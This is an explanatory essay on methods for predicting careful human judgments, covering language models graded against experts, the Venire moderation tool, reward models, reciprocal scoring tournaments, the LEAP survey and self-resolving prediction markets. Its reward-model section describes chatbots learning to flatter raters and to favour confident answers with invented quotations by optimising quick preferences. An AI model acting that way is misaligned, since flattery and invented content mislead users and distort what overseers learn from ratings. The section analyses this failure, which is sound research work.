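The software had to predict the final probability a person would give in answer to a question, whether or not that probability was accurate. In most cases, the researchers also withheld the person's own quick answer to the question, so the software had to rely on other people's answers and on the person's answers to other questions. The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions.

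| Method | Political claims | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best method, with all the training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best method, with about 3% of the slow judgments | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Average answer to true or false statements, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The square roots of these errors are easier to interpret. Someone who always predicted 50% would typically miss by 37 percentage points. The best method reduced this to 35 points for political claims and 31 for estimation.

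That method combined all the answers to a question and fitted a trend over time, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. The last row comes from a method that used information on whether each statement was true, and accordingly predicted the average answer people gave to true or false statements. It worked best for political claims. For estimation, other people's answers were a better guide than the truth, probably because people often make the same mistakes.

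Using fast judgments in place of slow ones has looked promising in an easy test. With about 3% of the slow judgments in the training data, the best methods kept roughly two thirds of their improvement over always predicting 50%. The test was easy because slow answers were not very different from fast ones, which Evans and colleagues listed as the first of three reasons their data were unsuitable for the purpose. Extra time made people more confident and somewhat more accurate, but less so than the researchers had hoped. They recommended tasks in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little.

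The software also had little chance to learn how participants differed, such as that one knew more about sport and another about science. Half of them answered five questions or fewer in each task, and the best two thirds may all have been equally skilled. Many answers carried little information, since people were nearly certain about the easy questions and close to 50% on the hard ones.

Finally, the software could not use the text of the questions, so it could not usefully predict answers to a question until some people had answered it. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the researchers found it hard to train the language models of the time on so few without the models memorising the examples.

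The data included rulings by professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact, which the researchers used to decide whether political claims were true. The researchers noted that these rulings are themselves especially slow expert judgments that software could try to predict, but they didn't attempt it.

### Language models beside human experts

The difficulty with reading questions has largely gone away. Today's language models have already learned about language and the world from vast amounts of text, so they don't need millions of example questions to recognise a hard one. The other two difficulties remain, because a better model cannot make up for missing records of how a particular person thinks or how that person's views change with more work.

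Most recent studies ask a model to grade something and compare its grades with specialists' grades. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a model and three experts graded answers about cancer patients, and the model matched an expert's grade 80.1% of the time on average. Whether this is impressive depends on how often the model and an expert would agree by chance and how often the experts agree with one another.

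Researchers often correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each approve half of all answers, they would be expected to agree 50% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

By such measures, models often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared ratings of how people respond to someone who needs support. *PRBench* (2025) had experts and models check answers to professional questions against a list of criteria. *InsightPro* (2026) used three experts' scores for 72 research ideas and found that GPT-6 Astra matched those scores more closely than weaker models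 did.

| Study | Measure | Model with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* | Median kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| *PRBench*, GPT-4.1 | Average kappa | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra | Average correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The reasoning behind bootstrapping implies that a model could agree with experts more closely than they agree with one another. Suppose that each expert's score for a research idea is a view they all share plus some personal noise, and that any two experts' scores correlate at 0.57. A model that predicted the shared view exactly would add no noise of its own, so its scores would correlate with each expert's at √0.57, or about 0.75. If Astra's 0.59 is its average correlation with individual experts, it still has plenty of room for improvement.

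Some comparisons also make the model look better than it is by measuring it against an average of several experts. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model's correlation with the mean of 16 experts was much higher than the typical correlation between two of them. But an ordinary expert would also do well on that test, because averaging cancels much of the noise. If any two experts correlate at 0.50, a seventeenth will correlate at about 0.69 with the mean of the other 16. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) calls a similar result of its own a statistical artifact, and *What Users Cannot See* (2026), on emotional support from chatbots, warns against reading such figures as evidence that models beat human raters.

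Models can also rank things much as experts do while giving very different scores. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) compared a panel of models with crop scientists who rated advice for rice farmers in Japan. Across 11 successive versions of the advice, the two groups' scores rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.94. But the models scored the advice higher on every criterion, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. An organiser could use a few expert verdicts to correct a constant gap like this. The individual models also varied a lot, and the model that had written the advice was the worst at identifying the scientists' favourite version.

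In other fields, models still agree poorly with experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 12 models on replies to hateful posts. OLMo 2 32B agreed best with the experts overall, but when choosing the better of two replies to the same post, its average kappa with them was only 0.11, compared with 0.39 with the other models. An organiser who has several models but no expert verdicts could easily mistake the models' agreement with each other for a sign of accuracy.

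### Predicting a particular person

A model that agrees with experts in general may still be unable to predict a particular one. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested whether models tended to side with experts from certain specialties when reading cancer research, but three experts for each paper may have been too few to detect such a tendency.

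*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that predicts how each volunteer moderator of a Reddit forum would decide about a new comment. Moderators usually decide alone whether to remove a comment. In two earlier audits, moderators who judged comments for researchers differed from the forum's actual decision in 26% and 28% of cases. When the tool predicts that moderators would disagree, it recommends a panel.

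The system uses BERT, a small language model from 2018. During training, each comment comes after a code for the person who judged it, and the model learns what each code implies about that person's decisions. This suits real forums, where the records usually contain only one moderator's decision about each comment, while a system that learned directly from disagreements would need several.

Koshy and colleagues first tested Venire on 107,620 comments from social media, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. It predicted 82% of individual ratings correctly, compared with 71% for always predicting "not toxic". Predicting disagreement was harder. About 30% of comments split the raters three to two, so always predicting no such split would be right 70% of the time. Venire's accuracy was also 70% when it was not given the raters' identities, and 73% when it was.

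Even so, Venire was useful for deciding which comments needed a panel, because that requires only a rough ranking. In a simulation, sending a third of the comments to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. In a second test, which used a real rule from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView and much less training data, Venire had to send 60%. Neither test shows how accurately Venire would predict an experienced team, because the raters in the first were not the moderators of any one forum and those in the second were paid crowdworkers.

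A scheme like Gooen's could use the same method to choose which questions the expert should judge. Unlike Christiano's proposal, it would not need bettors to notice a mistake, but it would miss any mistake that all the predicted judges share.

### Reward models

The most widespread use of software to predict human judgment is probably the training of chatbots. Developers first ask people to compare pairs of answers and say which is better. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict those choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

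1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

With equal scores, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 points makes it 88%. Training adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to each actual choice. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a reward model is trained to forecast human verdicts. The developers then use the reward model to score far more answers than people could read, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

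As in Samantha's arrangement, people judge a small share of the cases and forecasts cover the rest. But the people who train a reward model often spend only a few minutes on each comparison. If they don't check quotations, they may prefer a confident answer that contains an invented one, and the reward model will correctly predict that preference. Evans and colleagues saw the same weakness in video recommendations. Clicks and likes reflect quick reactions, but a student would rather know what someone thought of a lecture after checking its sources.

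The difference between quick and careful judgments matters more when software uses predicted judgments to pick the best of many options. Suppose that a lecture's quick appeal is the sum of its real quality and its polish, which vary equally and are unrelated. Quick appeal and quality then correlate at 0.71. Among 1,000 lectures, the one with the most quick appeal will on average be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality and the same in polish, while the lecture of highest quality will be about 3.2 above the mean in quality. Half of the selected lecture's lead in quick appeal comes from polish, even though quick appeal predicts quality quite well across all the lectures. Training a chatbot to please raters involves the same kind of selection, which is one way chatbots learn to flatter.

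Developers could ask people to spend hours on each comparison, but would get far fewer comparisons. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans on the 2018 study, connects this problem to a longer-term plan for safe AI. A person would reach careful conclusions with the help of software, and developers would train a fast system to predict those conclusions. The fast system would then help the person with harder questions, whose answers would be used to train the next system. The predictions would have to stay well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, so that the system could ask a person when it was unsure. Otherwise, mistakes from one round could carry over into the next.

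### Conclusions that take hours

The evidence is much stronger for quick ratings than for conclusions that take hours of work. The bootstrapping experiments mostly used short profiles of patients, students or companies. The recent comparisons with language models mostly involve grading a text that an expert can read in one sitting. In the 2018 study, the "slow" judgments took a few minutes.

Court prediction is the main exception, since justices spend months on a case and the best model correctly predicted 82% of one term's outcomes. But the Supreme Court is unusually well suited to prediction, because its justices have voted on hundreds of earlier cases and the lawyers set out the main arguments in writing beforehand. A researcher like Van Nostrand has a much shorter record and chooses which sources to read, so a model would have to predict what she will find as well as how she will weigh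 it.

A high score could also be misleading if most careful verdicts match the expert's first guess. Suppose an expert gives quick answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and changes 20 of them after a day's research on each. A model that repeated the quick answers would be right 80% of the time. A model that is right 85% of the time may have predicted 77 of the 80 unchanged answers and only 8 of the 20 changes. An organiser should report the model's accuracy separately for the 20 questions where research changed the expert's answer.

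A direct test would need one expert to record a quick probability and then a researched verdict for each of about 100 new claims. The model would receive the claims, the quick answers and the expert's earlier writing, and would predict the researched verdicts. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than both the quick answers and the same model's estimates made without any information about the expert. If those estimates were equally accurate, the test would not show that the model had learned anything about the expert. At three hours per claim and $50 an hour, the expert's 300 hours would cost $15,000. This is a small sum for a company that trains language models, though a leading specialist would charge much more.

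## What happens when forecasters predict a panel instead of a person?

Predicting a single expert makes sense only if that person's research can settle the question. An epidemiologist could spend a year estimating how many lives a national mask mandate would have saved and still not convince other epidemiologists, and nobody can look up how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing the expert with other forecasters. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that have no contact. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to the other team's median. That median replaces the expert's conclusion, so the organiser never needs to know the true answer.

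### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Such a scheme could easily reward forecasters who do no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They cannot talk to each other, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer, so they could win by all answering zero.

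If all three say zero, they all win, and none of them can gain by switching, because if one answer differs, nobody wins. Economists call this an equilibrium. All three saying 100 million is another equilibrium, and so is all three saying 500 million. Reaching 500 million takes the most work and pays no more than the others. The organiser can't tell them to say 500 million, because that is the answer the organiser is trying to find out.

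Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know the group contains at least one person like her. An answer of zero can no longer win, because Anna won't give it. Bob and Charlie can match her only by doing the modelling too, and they will do it if the prize is worth the trouble. The only equilibrium left is the one at 500 million. Bob and Charlie don't need to know which of the others is diligent, but they do need to believe that everyone who does the modelling will reach the same answer. That is a lot to assume about the next century's pandemics, since two careful modellers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

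In a real tournament, Karger and colleagues would rely on recruitment rather than on one person like Anna. If all the forecasters have strong records and know this about each other, they should expect careful answers from the other team. The researchers would also keep the teams anonymous so that friends on opposite sides could not agree on their numbers. Everyone would have to contribute visibly to their team's discussions.

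### The pull towards shared information

Diligent forecasters may still hold back what they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a game in which two players win by typing the same label for a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

Karger and colleagues' remedy is to make the teams large and let information flow freely within them. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure but important article, the chance that a team of 50 misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works much less well for rarer knowledge. If each person has only a 1% chance of finding the article, the team misses it 61% of the time.

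The researchers also give a small mathematical model. A forecaster who reports f loses α(f − truth)² for missing the truth, which they care about for its own sake, and π(f − others' average)² for missing the other forecasts, which affects their prize. The report that minimises the expected loss is a weighted average:

f = (α × best estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others' forecasts)/(α + π).

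The formula printed in the paper omits the division by α + π. Without that division, a forecaster with both weights equal to 1 who expected both quantities to be 100 would report 200.

In the paper's model, forecasters have only their own evidence, so their best guess of the others' average is their own estimate of the truth. The two quantities in the formula are then equal, and forecasters do best by answering honestly. This changes when they also share some evidence. Suppose everyone has read a report predicting 200,000 deaths, and one forecaster's private analysis, which is equally reliable, points to 320,000. That forecaster's best estimate is 260,000. But the others have read the report and not the analysis, so their average will probably be lower. If agreement has half the weight, the forecaster should submit a forecast below 260,000. The others have the same reason to stay close to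 the report's figure, which gives the forecaster even more reason to do so.

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin worked out in 2002 where this process ends. If r is the share of the weight that goes to agreement, or π/(α + π), the weight on private information is

(1 − r) × private precision / [(1 − r) × private precision + public precision],

where precision is 1 divided by the variance of a source's error. With equal precisions and r = 1/2, private information gets 0.5/1.5, or a third of the weight, although an honest estimate would give it half. The forecaster therefore reports 240,000. This is consistent with what the others do. If they also give their private information a third of the weight, the forecaster expects their average to be 220,000, and 240,000 is halfway between that and 260,000.

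| Share of weight on agreement | Weight on private information | Forecaster's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 260,000 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 240,000 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 211,000 |
| 1 | 0% | 200,000 |

Economists call these beauty-contest incentives, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. If the organiser offers a larger prize, forecasters work harder, but r also rises, so their forecasts reflect less of what they learn.

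Adding more forecasters does not solve the problem. If the true figure is 320,000, the average of many honest forecasts will be 60,000 too low because of the faulty report. If agreement gets half the weight, the average will be 80,000 too low. Both teams will make the same error, and the organiser will see them agree almost perfectly.

### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, on topics including COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, which the researchers described as a Brier score. Another could win them for coming closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, a lottery decided who won. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same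 questions under the accuracy rule.

For each question, participants gave a central forecast and the figures they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers standardised the errors so that the control group's average was 0 and its standard deviation was 1. Lower numbers are better. Even the control group's median is below 0, because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.

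| Group | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, all five figures | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On central forecasts, forecasters who predicted the superforecasters did as well as those who predicted the outcome, and both groups clearly beat the control group. Over all five figures combined, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring, and the difference was statistically significant.

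That small loss may not mean the forecasts were worse, because the five-figure measure penalises forecasters for reporting their uncertainty. It adds up the squared distances between each figure and the outcome. In the paper's example, someone predicts a temperature with figures of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and the outcome is 75. The penalty is 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 + 625 = 1,125. If the forecaster had put 80 for all five, as though certain, the penalty would have been 125. The measure is therefore not a proper scoring rule for a range of outcomes. Participants in the Brier group may have done better on it partly because they gave narrower ranges.

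As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters rather than each other, so the experiment did not test two equal teams. Ordinary participants had good reason to think that superforecasters would be more accurate than they were, so looking up the facts was a sensible way to predict the panel. Members of two equally skilled teams have less reason to trust each other's answers over their own. The questions were also about topics with excellent public information, such as oil prices and the weather, so staying close to that information would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

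Other experiments on paying people to match one another have had mixed results. Lehmann describes one from 2014 in which participants played a simple matching game over many rounds. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. But the game made it easy to coordinate. Telling the truth also took no effort, so the experiment could not test whether a flat fee makes people lazy. In a 2025 study of unlikely events, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcome. After reviewing more than 25 payment schemes for unverifiable answers, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too limited to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

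### Ranking pandemic policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the full method with two teams of about a dozen people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. The forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 as things stood, and under each of 11 policies and two packages of policies. They worked alone for four days, then discussed the questions within their teams for the rest of the two-week exercise.

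Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. The organisers avoided this problem by telling forecasters to assume that each policy would start immediately, with everything else unchanged. The difference between that forecast and the baseline is an estimate of the policy's effect.

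The forecasters expected a package that combined a mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks for everyone to save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000. That was less than the sum of their estimates for the three measures separately. They expected the mask mandate alone to save about 30,000 lives, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save almost none that year.

The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method produces stable rankings. The agreement is weak evidence that the rankings are right, since teams that read the same research will agree even if the research is wrong. Scott Alexander made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, after comparing the ranking with the study of COVID-19 policies that he considered the best available. The two were broadly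 similar, except that the forecasters rated stay-at-home orders much higher. But he wrote that even a perfect match wouldn't have impressed him much, because the forecasters could have repeated the results of the paper they thought was best, as he did.

Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later research. One analysis of 114 regions in Europe found that limits on large gatherings did little and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. The forecasters had said the same. Other researchers found only weak evidence that contact tracing worked, and the forecasters had put it near the bottom. The main mismatch was again the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters ranked as the best single policy, while several studies found little benefit. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most that American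 states imposed. That is plausible, but such differences in definition also make the agreements less impressive.

The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That error was more than twice the number of lives the forecasters expected the best package to save. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A ranking can still be right despite errors like these, but estimates of lives saved are probably wrong, because most policies save more lives in a larger epidemic.

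Few forecasters seem to have tried to game the scoring. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven sometimes reported something else, and they put the typical difference at about 15%. But the survey could not show whether forecasters had relied too heavily on shared sources, since people may do this without noticing.

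### Predicting one another about extinction

Reciprocal scoring looks most useful for questions about the distant future. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that tournaments on threats to humanity should measure how well participants predict each other's judgments, because the events give feedback too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included the question about Bostrom, did this with 169 superforecasters and specialists. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts.

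The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the specialists' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Some practical decisions depend on which group is right. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to study whether speeding up science is worth the risk of engineered pandemics, and estimated that the specialists' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the specialists' numbers imply that faster science is not worth the risk if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the superforecasters' numbers to lead to the same conclusion.

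Intersubjective accuracy seemed to offer a way to choose between the two groups. Participants who were better at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If the people who predict others best also predict the future best, the lower estimates deserve more trust.

But the same pattern could appear if people assume others think as they do. Suppose everyone predicts the superforecasters' median by reporting their own estimate. Someone who believes 7% will miss the actual median of 1% by six percentage points, while someone who believes 0.4% will miss it by only 0.6 points. The second person will look far more perceptive without having thought about anyone else. If most of the group expected disaster, the same habit would make pessimists look perceptive. A fairer test would measure how well people predict a group they disagree with.

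This kind of score also doesn't reveal biases that participants share. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants. But if the percentage format inflated everyone's estimates, participants could have predicted one another's answers perfectly while all being wrong about the risks.

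A panel's median also depends on who is in it, so a participant predicting the specialists' median was partly predicting which specialists would stay to the end. Another commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

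By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found only near-zero correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, so their records gave little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

But the groups made different mistakes. On four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. On climate technology, the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air were more than 30 times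 too high, and the specialists' forecast was almost twice the superforecasters'. A simple explanation is that specialists generally expect faster change, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate technology.

The AI results are still a problem for anyone who uses intersubjective accuracy to support the lower estimates of risk, since the two groups disagreed most about extinction from AI. But they don't show that the specialists' 6% is right, because AI can progress faster than superforecasters expect without being as dangerous as specialists fear. A more direct test would check whether the participants who predicted their peers best in 2022 also did best on the 38 resolved questions, particularly those about AI.

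### Reporting what a panel will say

The same institute later had trouble with a question about a panel's future opinion. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys specialists about AI. One survey question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel, the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

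Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The experts were therefore predicting the panel's choices, and the percentage they gave for a scenario can be far from its probability.

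Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert expects 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, because they are easily impressed or because the truth lies somewhere between two scenarios. The expected share is then

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%.

If a forecaster reported this expected share as the probability of rapid progress, the figure would be more than double the expert's own. The share can also be too low. If the expert thought rapid progress was 90% likely, with the same expectations about the panel, the expected share would be 73.5%.

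The share alone isn't enough to work out the probability. One expert might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will say "rapid". Another might be certain that the results will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will lean that way. To calculate the probability, researchers would also have to ask each expert what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if that scenario came true, and what share would if it did not.

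The institute accepted the criticism. Its report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. In a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, Bouchard says that the institute also revised its post about the report and quickly agreed to restore the words "best matching", which the original summary had left out. These words matter because an expert can choose the nearest scenario without thinking it describes events accurately. Bouchard's main objection, though, was that the "slow" scenario already described a lot of progress and so may have pushed people's answers upwards.

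An advantage of this question is that the institute can poll the panel in 2030 and score every expert without anyone having to decide whether a novel deserved a Pulitzer. The simplest improvement would be to ask each expert for two numbers: the probability they assign to the scenario and the share of the panel they expect to choose it.

### Markets that settle themselves

A later group of traders can also serve as the panel, with their market price settling an earlier group's bets. Astral Codex Ten describes a way to bet on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100 without tying up anyone's money for more than five years. Traders in 2095 would bet on the actual result, traders in 2090 would bet on the price in the 2095 market, and so on back to the present. Each group would be predicting people who know a little more than they do. The chain still ends with a real event,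 so it can't help with questions that never resolve.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, removed the event altogether. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a probability. After each forecast, there is a small chance that the market ends. The last forecast then takes the place of the true outcome, because the person who made it could learn from everyone before them. If the previous forecast was q₀, a forecaster who changes it to q receives

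z × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − z) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where z is the last forecast. A forecaster who moves the probability from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if the last forecast is 80%, and loses 0.06 if it is 40%.

A forecaster can dangerously influence the last forecaster, who settles the market. From a starting price of 50%, a forecaster who says 60% earns only 0.02 if the last forecast is also 60%. If both forecasts are 90%, the forecaster earns 0.37. Someone who believes 60% is therefore tempted to say 90% and hope that the last forecaster takes this as evidence. If the forecast were hidden, the forecaster would instead be tempted to stay close to what everyone believed at the start.

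Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by putting enough people between the two. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else knows that many others will bring new evidence before the market ends. They prove that one person's influence shrinks towards zero as independent clues accumulate. By their formula, if each forecaster has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters guarantee that an exaggeration shifts the expected final forecast by at most one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires 149 later forecasters.

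These numbers make the scheme expensive. The organiser would set a 1 in 95 chance of stopping after each forecast to have, on average, 50 forecasters whose pay depends on their forecasts, followed by 45 who receive a flat fee. Each forecaster would then have about a 38% chance of receiving the flat fee whatever they forecast.

The scheme deals with the lazy equilibrium that Anna, Bob and Charlie faced. If everyone repeats the first forecast, nobody improves on the one before, so nobody earns anything. But the proof that forecasters will be honest assumes that they start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have independent clues. Forecasters who have all read the same flawed paper do not have independent clues, and the last of them will probably repeat the paper's mistake.

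Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their design, but none seems to have appeared. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) tested a simpler version in which the closing price settles every bet. They asked six people to estimate the share of black balls in an imaginary urn over ten rounds. In each round, three people traded in this kind of market and the other three in an ordinary market that paid according to the true share. Everyone saw the results of five random draws from the urn, and nobody knew when trading would stop.

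The self-resolving markets had a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. But one round accounts for nearly all the difference. The urn in that round was 28% black, and the ordinary market closed at 72% while the self-resolving one closed at 24%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. In a follow-up experiment, *Self-resolving information markets: a comparative study* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) also found practically the same accuracy in both kinds of market.

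Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams think traders take the question at face value because it is the only thing they can all expect one another to use. One participant gave almost the same explanation unprompted. The instructions may have helped by describing the closing price as the market's judgment in light of the draws. Honesty was also unusually easy because traders had no outside opinions about the urn and no wish to sway what the public believed about its contents.

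On a question about vaccines or elections, somebody might try to manipulate the price. In an ordinary market, a trader who knows the truth can profit by betting against the manipulator and waiting for the result, but in a self-resolving market that trader loses money if the manipulated price lasts until the close. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams name manipulation as a priority for future research. One possible defence is to reserve the final places for forecasters the organiser already trusts, an option Srinivasan and colleagues mention. The earlier forecasters would then be predicting a panel of experts again, and the organiser would again have to find experts who deserve that trust.

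## What can be learned from people who predict a verdict and disagree with it?

A forecaster can predict an expert's conclusion and still disagree with it. In the water-filter example, the forecaster predicted a verdict of 65% but privately put the chance at 20%. The best-developed methods for using such pairs of numbers come from research on crowds, where each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer.

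### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) begins with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large and historic city. A minority say no, probably because they know the capital is Harrisburg. The researchers also ask everyone what percentage of other people will say yes. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

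Suppose that 65% of people answer yes and that, on average, people predict 75% will. No gets 35% of the vote, ten points more than predicted, so the method chooses no, which is correct. Predictions for yes are high because people who think Philadelphia is the capital assume that others agree, and people who know it is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong.

A simple model with two possible worlds shows why this works. In the actual world, Philadelphia is not the capital and 65% of people say yes. In the other world, it is the capital and 90% say yes. Everyone knows these two percentages, but nobody knows for certain which world they live in. Before consulting their own memory, they all give a 45% chance that Philadelphia is the capital.

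By Bayes' rule, someone whose memory points to yes raises that 45% to

(0.45 × 0.90)/(0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.65) = 53%,

and someone whose memory points to no lowers it to 19%. Each person predicts the yes vote by averaging over the two worlds:

- yes voters predict 0.53 × 90% + 0.47 × 65% = 78%
- no voters predict 0.19 × 90% + 0.81 × 65% = 70%

Since 65% of people are yes voters, the average prediction is 75%.

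The first of the general proof's two steps is that an answer gets more votes in the world where it is right than in the world where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of those two vote shares equals the answer's odds according to the people who chose it, divided by its odds before anyone consulted their own evidence. This ratio is above 1 because people who choose an answer think it more likely than people who don't. In the example, the odds of "no" are about 4.3 among people who voted "no" and were 1.2 beforehand. The ratio is 3.5, which matches the "no" vote shares of 35% in the actual world and 10% in the other.

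The other step is that everyone's prediction is an average of the vote shares in the two worlds. An average can't exceed the larger of the two shares, so nobody predicts a larger share for the right answer than it gets, and anyone with any doubt predicts a smaller one. So in a large enough crowd, the right answer always gets a larger share than predicted.

Asking people how confident they are cannot replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two questions that produce identical votes and identical confidence but have different answers. (Columbia really is the capital of South Carolina.)

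| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Everyone started out assuming odds of 7 to 5 in favour of Philadelphia on one question and 2 to 1 against Columbia on the other. This difference shows up in the predictions but not in the votes or confidence.

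### When the method fails

The proof assumes a very large crowd of honest people who start from the same beliefs, reason by Bayes' rule and know how the vote would split if each answer were true. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. If people predict the vote by assuming that the answer they think more likely is true, the right answer still gets a larger share of the vote than predicted. If they find the prediction too hard and guess an even split, the result moves closer to that of an ordinary majority vote.

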